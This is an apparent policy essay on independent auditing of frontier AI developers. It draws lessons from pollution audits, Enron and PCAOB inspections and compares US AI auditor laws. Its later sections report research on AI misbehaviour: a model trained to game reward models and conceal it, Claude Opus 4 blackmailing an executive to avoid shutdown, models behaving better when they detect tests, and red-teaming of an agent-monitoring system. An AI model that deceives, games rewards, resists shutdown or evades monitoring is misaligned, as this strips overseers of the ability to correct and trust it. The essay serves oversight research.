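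The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A generous fee alone wouldn't stop a plant from paying for a good report on the side. With backchecks alone, auditors hoping for repeat business would still gain from being lenient, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. They also have some non-randomised evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. Some false reporting continued after the reform, when 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings still fell in the suspicious band just under the limit, against 14 percent of the backchecks.

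Backchecks suit chimney tests because the dust in a chimney has a true concentration, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get close to it. They would also suit an AI compliance audit fairly well, because a second auditor can go through the same records. They would work much less well for an adequacy assessment, because if two honest experts disagreed about the chance of a disaster, nobody could tell whose pay to cut.

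Random assignment would also cost more, because a new auditor might need months to learn how an AI company's systems fit together, whereas any certified team can sample a chimney. Assigning an auditor for three years, with no renewal, would spread that cost and still remove the hope of being rehired by that client. This wouldn't be enough alone, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were filing false reports.

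### Enron, Andersen and the inspectors

American financial auditing also had a crisis, which led to a different remedy. Enron, a Houston energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years, partly by keeping debts in partnerships outside its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

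Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as federal investigators closed in, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost ceased to exist. The case challenges the view that reputation keeps auditors honest, because Andersen's partners risked the firm's enormous reputation for a client that paid a million dollars a week.

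Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, although a committee of independent directors now has to do the hiring. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US markets, testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress rejected the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

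So the American system depends heavily on inspection. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures, which the PCAOB published on August 13, 2026:

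| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the figures don't give the failure rate for audits in general. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) says in its KPMG report. Still, even the 8 percent figure means that inspectors found too little evidence behind about 20 of 256 Big Four audits, more than twenty years after Enron. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected much higher, at 39 percent in 2024, down from 46 percent. Its staff faulted 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits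 they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The drop at the Big Four may be real. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the industry's own Center for Audit Quality, describes meaningful progress on problems that earlier inspections identified. But *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives reasons for suspicion. It puts the odds that chance alone produced the improvement at 1 in 14,000, and notes that extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff.

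In 2025 the Big Four reports all carried the same date, but in 2026 two were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and Ernst & Young's July 22. One explanation, which the post describes as speculation, is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its inspectors had proposed. The law lets firms request this in private. The odds calculated in the post rule out luck, but they don't show whether audits got better, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors picked different audits. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which fits any of these three explanations.

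Worryingly for AI, a government can weaken an inspector without changing the law. The PCAOB at least has to publish a report on every inspection of a public-company auditor, which is how outsiders noticed that something might be wrong. But its inspections are weaker than Gujarat's backchecks in one respect, because PCAOB staff mainly examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, whereas the engineering colleges took new readings at the chimney.

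### California's auditor laws

California has the most detailed rules in force for AI auditors, but no law there requires a frontier developer to hire one. Business groups objected to outside audits in earlier bills, arguing that the profession barely existed and had no agreed standards or discipline. In September 2026 the state addressed part of that objection by regulating the auditors first. MLex expects other states to follow in 2027.

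One of the two new laws, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate qualified auditors as IVOs. An IVO must stay free of the audited company's control. It may charge that company "reasonable market rates" but may not accept pay that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

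The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a more ambitious June draft, in which a seven-member commission would have written both minimum and more demanding standards for AI safety. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that any seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

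SB 813 gives companies a reason to buy an audit even though they don't have to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might treat a good report as a sign of care. This also makes a favourable report more valuable, which is a concern when the company chooses the auditor.

The other law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 for anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting wrongdoing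 or punish them for it.

The independence rules extend to individual staff. A briefing on Mondaq explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. The rule on auditors taking jobs with a company they audit is weaker. The enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way, so a lead auditor could apply days after finishing a lenient report. An early draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules and answer to the state's accountancy board instead.

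On September 18, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Newsom sped them up with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency now has until May 1, 2027, to publish its criteria for IVOs. The registry must also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives the deadline as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another. In the order, Newsom also requested expert recommendations by November 16, 2026, on stronger measures, including having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and stationing IVO staff inside frontier AI companies. Permanent staff would see far more than visitors do, but they would also get to know the people they were checking, and the psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues worry about that kind of closeness.

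### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide who may assess the largest developers. An organization seeking a licence as an IVO would have to submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. Read strictly, the independence requirement might exclude every applicant, since an IVO would depend on fees from AI companies. The Under Secretary would presumably set a looser standard when writing the rules on conflicts of interest.

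The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO submitted a misleading plan, departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence, used methods that technology had made obsolete or broke its other duties under the bill.

An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer ignoring that advice. This is a strong answer to the rehiring problem, because a lenient report might please the client but would leave the IVO without a defence if the model later proved dangerous. However, the threat depends on the Under Secretary's willingness to carry it out, and if there were just two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary might be reluctant to close one.

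The extra assessments that the Under Secretary could order might serve as backchecks, because one of their permitted purposes is to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't require backchecks, or say that they should be random or done by a different organization. The Under Secretary could fix much of this without waiting for Congress by announcing that a different IVO would repeat part of, say, one assessment in five.

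Payment gets less attention. The bill bans the auditors who check compliance from having financial interests or charging fees that depend on the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Each developer would still choose its own IVO. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and how independent they were. Those reports could matter if a future administration lost interest in supervising IVOs, as critics fear has happened with the PCAOB.

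None of these rules has the full set of features that worked in Gujarat:

| Feature in Gujarat | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act's IVOs | US financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No | No | No, but the developer must choose a licensed IVO | No, but independent directors choose |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | No, but pay can't depend on results | No, but an IVO's pay can't depend on results | No, and conflict rules are left to regulations | No |
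| Outsiders repeat a random sample of the work | No | No | Possible, but neither required nor random | Inspectors review a sample, mostly chosen by risk |
| Accuracy raises the auditor's pay | No | No | No, but missing a serious problem can cost the licence | No, but the PCAOB can fine auditors |

Of the AI regimes, Illinois's differs most from Gujarat's audit system. It is also the only one with a compulsory audit already in law. Its auditors need no licence, and nobody has the job of inspecting their work.

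A central pool to pay auditors may be the easiest missing piece to add, because at least one developer has suggested something like it. The California committee's analysis quotes a policy framework in which Anthropic proposed government money or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one company. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. A pool wouldn't help much, however, if each developer still chose its own auditor, because the auditor would still depend on the developer for its next contract.

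### Competing private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed giving private overseers a bigger role through "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to sign up with one. The regulators could have powers such as imposing fines, and would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking safety. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs resemble these regulators in some ways but could not impose fines.

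Competition among regulators could produce expertise that governments can't build fast enough, but regulators might also compete to please the companies they regulate. Duflo and colleagues mention research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

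Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay such regulators. In the model, a regulator can use good tests, which cost 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or cheap tests, which catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they act, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator uses good tests. Unsafe companies develop AI faster, but they risk a disaster and must slow down if caught. Over time, regulators and companies copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

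One paper compares two ways of paying regulators. A "bounty" rewards the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. The payment was 1.2 units in the main examples.

The bounty can discourage good regulation because the government pays it only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Suppose companies behave safely whenever they face a good regulator. That regulator has spent 1 unit and has nobody to catch, so its payoff is −1. A cheap regulator catches nobody either, but has spent nothing, so its payoff is 0. Regulators then learn to be cheap, and companies go back to being unsafe.

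With the vigilant payment, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 units because its companies are safe, and ends up at 0.2. The cheap regulator's companies are unsafe, it misses them, and it loses the payment and ends up at 0. Now it pays to be good. More generally, if cheap tests catch an unsafe company with probability p and good tests cost c more, the payment g must satisfy

g > c / (1 − p²).

With c = 1 and p = 0, anything above 1 is enough. If cheap tests caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33. (The square seems to be there because each regulator watches two competing companies, and has to catch both if both are unsafe.)

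Vigilant payments didn't make every regulator good. If all the companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a good regulator catches both of its companies only 36 percent of the time, so its expected payment is 0.43 units, less than the cost of the tests. A bigger payment would fix this, but it might also keep regulators putting pressure on companies when the risk was too low to justify it.

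The main examples look slightly rigged against the bounty, because 1.2 units was too small in any case. Even if every company were unsafe, a good regulator would spend 1 unit and expect only 0.72 back in bounties. But the main argument still holds, because a regulator that scares all its companies into behaving will never collect a bounty of any size.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI audits. The first is that the government later discovers which unsafe companies a regulator missed, so it needs some capacity to check for itself, as the backchecks did in Gujarat. The second is that each company is matched with a regulator and can't shop for a lenient one, which leaves out the conflict of interest that ruined Gujarat's original audits. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to be lenient, and they list collusion and capture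 as problems for later work. The result is a good reason not to pay auditors per violation found, but it isn't evidence that a competitive market in auditors would be honest.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences is somewhat like a vigilant payment, because an IVO keeps its income unless it misses something serious. The rule would be more like one if the government paid the IVO.

### Whether victims should be able to sue the auditor

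An IVO that did careless work could lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act, but the people harmed would find it very hard to sue. The July text makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. The conduct of an IVO that followed its duties and the government's rules wouldn't meet that definition.

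Suppose an IVO's plan promises two weeks of biology tests, its staff do only two days because they are busy, and the model later helps someone kill 60 people. The families would probably lose a suit against the IVO, because negligence isn't willful misconduct. If the model instead shut down a power grid and caused $3 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the grid's owners couldn't sue the IVO, even if it had lied.

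One argument for immunity is that an IVO could face claims far larger than it could pay. The bill counts property damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe. An IVO with $40 million in annual revenue would need 25 years of revenue to pay that much, and might not find an insurer. Careful firms with substantial assets might therefore stay out of the business, leaving it to firms with no assets at risk. Firms that did enter would have reason to fill their reports with disclaimers and leave out any doubts that a lawyer could quote later. It is also somewhat fair to make the developer the main target of lawsuits, because it built the model and decided to release it.

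But immunity removes a check that doesn't depend on the regulator. If the Under Secretary were understaffed or friendly to the industry, victims' lawyers might be the only people with a strong reason to examine an IVO's work. The threat of losing a licence is also weak against a firm that already plans to close or sell itself. Industry groups, as well as safety campaigners, have called for accountability. In the letter quoted by the California committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. Their point is fair, though they were opposing an auditor bill at the time and so had an interest in asking for strict requirements.

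The July text grants more immunity than the argument for it justifies. Fear of an unpayable claim is a reason to limit damages for honest mistakes, but not to protect an IVO that lies about a model and causes only financial loss. Congress could instead cap damages for negligence at, for example, ten times the IVO's yearly fee from that developer, and set no cap for deliberate or reckless failures. On a $5 million fee, the cap would be $50 million, which would be a serious loss for the IVO but one an insurer might be willing to cover. It would pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, but it would give the IVO a reason to spend the full two weeks on the biology tests.

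The immunity also applies only to licensed IVOs, not to auditors who check a developer's compliance under the same bill or the Illinois law. A firm that did both jobs for one developer could therefore be sued for miscounting the sessions that staff had reviewed, but not for carelessly declaring the whole system safe.

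## Giving the auditor access and testing for misalignment

Even with a generous budget, an independent auditor could miss a dangerous model if the developer showed her only the public product. She could also miss misalignment if the model behaved differently during testing.

### What each level of access can establish

Larkspur, the invented developer that passed its compliance audit but failed its adequacy assessment, could give an auditor as little as an ordinary customer account. With that, she can prove that the product does something bad. For example, if it explains how to make a nerve agent, she can save the answer and others can try the same question. She can't conclude much from a refusal, because it may come from a filter separate from the model, which Larkspur could change next week. She also can't see unreleased models or the agents Larkspur runs internally.

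The auditor would learn more from unrestricted queries. Larkspur could switch off its filters, lift the limit on how many questions she asks, and show her the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering). She could then estimate what the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards. The number of queries matters because bad behaviour may be rare. If a model tries to evade monitoring in one session out of 10,000, she needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

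Companies have granted this kind of access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment in the agents that AI companies use internally.

An auditor uses internal records and staff interviews to find out what the company did. Querying the model cannot show whether Larkspur's staff read the 1 percent of agent sessions they had promised to read. Records can also reveal problems that arose during training. When an OpenAI agent copied a program instead of recreating it, the evidence was in the training run, along with the reward the agent received. But records mostly contain what somebody at the company thought worth recording, so an auditor who relies on them can miss the same problems the company missed.

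With the model's weights and training data, an auditor can study the model's internals as well as its outputs. She can measure its internal activity while it answers, retrain a copy to bring out abilities it isn't showing, compare versions from before and after a stage of training, and search the data for anything that might have caused bad behavior. Developers are especially reluctant to share weights, because a thief who copied them would have the whole model. But the auditor can run her own software on Larkspur's computers without taking a copy away.

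The most useful kind of access depends on the auditor's job. A compliance auditor should care more about records and interviews, since checking how many sessions the staff read, for example, doesn't require the weights. An auditor looking for a hidden aim might find the training data more useful than all the board minutes.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares the access that AI laws and guidelines implicitly assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely had. At least one claim in each of its seven main cases, which include California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, needed more access than evaluators had. The comparison uses voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 and excludes one-off arrangements, so it leaves out METR's 2026 work at the four companies. The gap may have narrowed at those companies, but only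 because they agreed to give more access.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of checking behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
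| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions and a wider examination | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In Larkspur's case, an auditor doing a light check might accept a spreadsheet showing which sessions the staff had read. A more demanding auditor would draw her own sample from the logs and interview the people who did the reading. To rule out deception, she would have to establish that the logs were complete and that Larkspur wasn't running other agents on computers it hadn't told her about. The difficulty of doing this helps explain why Brundage and colleagues think the highest level needs more research.

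The Illinois law doesn't require the audit report to state a level of assurance. Stating one would take little effort and would help readers who can't judge from the methods section how thorough the audit was.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They think an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. This is a problem for yearly audits, since a developer may replace the model a month after the auditor leaves. They propose examining slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically.

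### The access clauses in Illinois and Congress

The Illinois General Assembly and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, both give auditors a right of access. The wording differs in ways that could matter:

| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must open | All "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other necessary information | The same, unredacted |
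| How soon | Not specified | Timely | Timely, on request |
| Reasons for imposing security limits | Trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | The same | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Limits allowed | Restrictions on notes, copying and removing materials, review on the developer's premises, confidentiality rules, and others | The same | Reasonable security and confidentiality rules, "narrowly tailored" to their purpose |
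| Duty to report limits on access | None stated | None stated | Yes, if the limit is material |

An Illinois developer could argue that "materials" means documents, so the auditor has no right to interview anyone or run a model. The auditor could reasonably answer that she has to assess the authority of the senior compliance staff, which she can hardly do without speaking to them. Still, she might spend weeks of the audit arguing about it.

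None of the three clauses mentions weights or training data. The word "systems" in the federal clause probably covers both if the assessor needs them, and an IVO could strengthen its case for access by including tests on model internals in the plan it submits for its licence. An Illinois auditor's job is to check compliance, so she would have more trouble showing that she needed the weights, unless the developer had promised in its own framework to run tests that use them.

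The security limits aren't unreasonable, because an audit firm holding several AI companies' secrets would attract thieves. But they can affect how an auditor works. Suppose she wants to check two million agent sessions for signs of evasion. That is too many for people to read, so she would want an AI model to go through them. If she can't copy the logs, she has to do this on the developer's computers, possibly using the same model she is supposed to be checking.

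The rule for IVOs is better here because the developer must keep its restrictions narrow and the IVO must report any that seriously limit its work. Extending the reporting duty to compliance auditors would add almost no burden. Both texts also make it easier to share an unreleased model, because giving it to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it.

### Searching for a planted objective

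An alignment audit investigates whether a model has aims its developers didn't intend. It is hard to tell whether such audits work, because nobody knows what aims a real model has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, dealt with this by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit to earn high scores without being more helpful. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 made-up quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those quirks and to avoid admitting what it was doing. The model also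 exploited quirks it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They combined methods such as unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

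Seth and Sankarapu cite the result in support of internal access, and it does support it, though four teams is a tiny sample. Every successful team had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. The training data also contained documents explaining the idea behind the objective. A team that noticed chocolate in strange places could search the data and find a written explanation. An objective that emerged by accident from badly designed rewards might leave no such documents.

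Querying a model can also help. In a follow-up study that wasn't blind, the researchers got revealing answers by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to withhold information had less effect. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but ordinary customer interfaces don't usually allow it. A law that guaranteed unrestricted queries would therefore give auditors some useful methods even if developers refused to grant deeper access.

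### Automated auditors, probes and tests of monitoring

Human teams are slow, so developers have started giving the job to AI agents. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent working alone found the planted objective in 13 percent of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably out of date. The pooling result still suggests that an auditor can partly make up for a mediocre agent by running it many times.

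Other researchers look for signs of deception inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical detector trained on a model's internal activity, using examples labelled honest or deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu report an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest ones. They describe another in which a reasoning model's internal intention to refuse dropped sharply before it began its final answer, a change that an observer couldn't have seen from the output alone.

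The probe results are impressive, but a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high when deception is rare. If 100 answers out of a million are deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Its accuracy was also measured on the kinds of deception in the experiment, and a model that had learned to deceive in some other way might produce different internal activity.

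Auditors can also test the safeguards around a model. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities. They were testing whether the monitoring would detect a misaligned model, which they could do without knowing whether any OpenAI model was actually misaligned.

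### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness threatens any audit that relies on watching behaviour. Artificial tests contain clues that they are not real, such as a company with an invented name, or a mailbox that holds a dozen emails instead of thousands, one of which reveals exactly the secret a scheming model would need.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) suggests how much a model's behavior can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In one scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was being tested.

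A test that the model recognised would have shown about an eighth as much blackmail as one it thought was real. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since the researchers didn't control what the model concluded. The model may have treated a staged scenario as an exercise with an obvious right answer, without trying to fool anyone. The auditor has the same problem either way, because she wants to know what the model does when it thinks the situation is real.

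Claude Opus 4 is old by the standards of late 2026, but the International AI Safety Report suggests that the problem is growing.

Auditors have some ways to deal with a model that suspects it is being tested, and most of them require more than a customer account. An auditor who can read the raw chain of thought can count how often the model writes that it is probably being tested, although it may suspect this without writing it down. If she has real session logs, she can build tests from genuine work, which contains fewer clues that it is a test. If she has the weights, she can weaken the internal activity associated with suspicion and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

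Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to detect when it was being tested. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that checked for signs of this test, including wheels that turned while the steering wheel stayed still. When the software detected a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

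Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen's cheating in 2014 by testing cars outside the laboratory. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. The researchers had hoped to show that diesels could meet America's strict limits.

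The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulators tested them again and found that the recall hadn't fixed them. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. Its total costs eventually passed €30 billion.

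The comparison with AI is imperfect because someone at Volkswagen decided to cheat, while a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Road-testing a polluting car is also much safer than releasing a possibly dangerous model to see what it does. But developers already use their models internally for real work, and the logs of that work are the closest thing an auditor has to a road test. A law that guarantees auditors access to these logs would probably be more useful than one that requires many more staged scenarios.

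### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 5 percent of models are dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned and 950 are sound. The table compares the test's results at an 80 percent detection rate with its results after evaluation awareness has cut that rate to 20 percent.

| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
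|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Misaligned and passed | 10 | 40 |
| Sound and flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Sound and passed | 855 | 855 |
| Share of flagged models that are misaligned | 40 of 135, about 30% | 10 of 105, about 10% |
| Share of passed models that are misaligned | 10 of 865, about 1.2% | 40 of 895, about 4.5% |

Even with the better test, about 70 percent of flagged models are sound, which is a good reason to treat a flag as grounds for an investigation and not as proof of a violation. Passing the better test lowers the chance of misalignment from 5 percent to 1.2 percent, but passing the weaker test lowers it only to 4.5 percent, so the auditor learns little from it.

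The 5 percent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. Fortunately the conclusion about the weaker test doesn't depend on it much. If d is the chance that the test flags a misaligned model and f is the chance that it flags a sound one, a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by

(1 − d) / (1 − f).

With d at 80 percent and f at 10 percent, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. With d at 20 percent, it is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, which barely changes the odds. If d fell to 10 percent, the test would flag misaligned and sound models equally often, so a pass would not change the odds.

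Running more tests may not help, because a model that recognises one staged scenario will probably recognise the others. Ten passes may then be little more evidence of alignment than one. If the tests were independent and each caught 20 percent of misaligned models, ten would together catch 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89), though they would also flag about 65 percent of sound models at least once.

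The important number is therefore d, and an auditor can't measure it on real misaligned models because she doesn't know which ones they are. She can measure it on models with planted objectives, as Marks and colleagues did with their four teams. An auditor who reports a clean result should also report how often the same methods found a planted problem.

### Can behavioural tests support what the law asks of them?

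Seth and Sankarapu make the strongest case against relying on behavioural tests. A model that hides a bad objective during every evaluation will produce the same test results as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the test results to the company's claim.

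They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a certain ability, or to put limits on bias, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence about hidden objectives and deception, while commercial and political pressure encourages everyone to accept the quicker behavioural tests. They point out that California's SB 53 kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped its outside safety determinations.

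The American laws don't demand this kind of proof. An Illinois auditor has to say whether the developer followed the Act and its own framework, and nobody has to certify that a model is free of hidden objectives. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would weigh benefits against risk, so evidence that a catastrophe is less likely would count even if it didn't rule one out. Seth and Sankarapu partly account for this by distinguishing what satisfies a statute from what an outsider can verify. But a customer who hears that a model "passed its safety audit" may well assume that the auditor checked more than they did.

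Their argument also depends on the model hiding its objective every time. A model that fails to hide it in one test out of five leaves evidence, and a test that catches 80 percent of bad models is useful but not conclusive. This is less reassuring if the detection rate is low, and evaluation awareness could lower that rate as models improve. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer also can't argue that its model is too weak to do damage.

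Looking inside the model might seem to be the answer. Seth and Sankarapu think it is necessary, but they accept that the methods aren't ready. They cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. So they propose a modest first step, in which developers would add three kinds of evidence to their existing voluntary arrangements with evaluators:

- results from linear probes
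- experiments that alter a model's internal activity to see which parts cause a behaviour
- comparisons of the model before and after training

They also propose that legislators limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. This seems sensible, though such a rule could become outdated because the field's methods change every year.

The most convincing reply is that the auditor can test whether Larkspur would notice a hidden aim in its model, which is easier than showing that the model has none and may be all she can do. She can have people, or models instructed to misbehave, try to get past the monitoring, and count how often they succeed. This test doesn't depend on the honesty of the model under suspicion. METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI. Larkspur, whose staff read 1 percent of sessions, would fail within a day.

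Monitoring won't work forever, because a very capable model might find a way around it that none of the testers thought of. But an auditor could check a monitoring requirement with existing methods, and can't yet do that for a requirement that a model be aligned.

### METR at Anthropic

The deepest outside review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its AI research. This matters for safety because dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly if AI speeds up the development of better AI. The review was not about any model's aims.

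Anthropic gave METR data on its training methods and computing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

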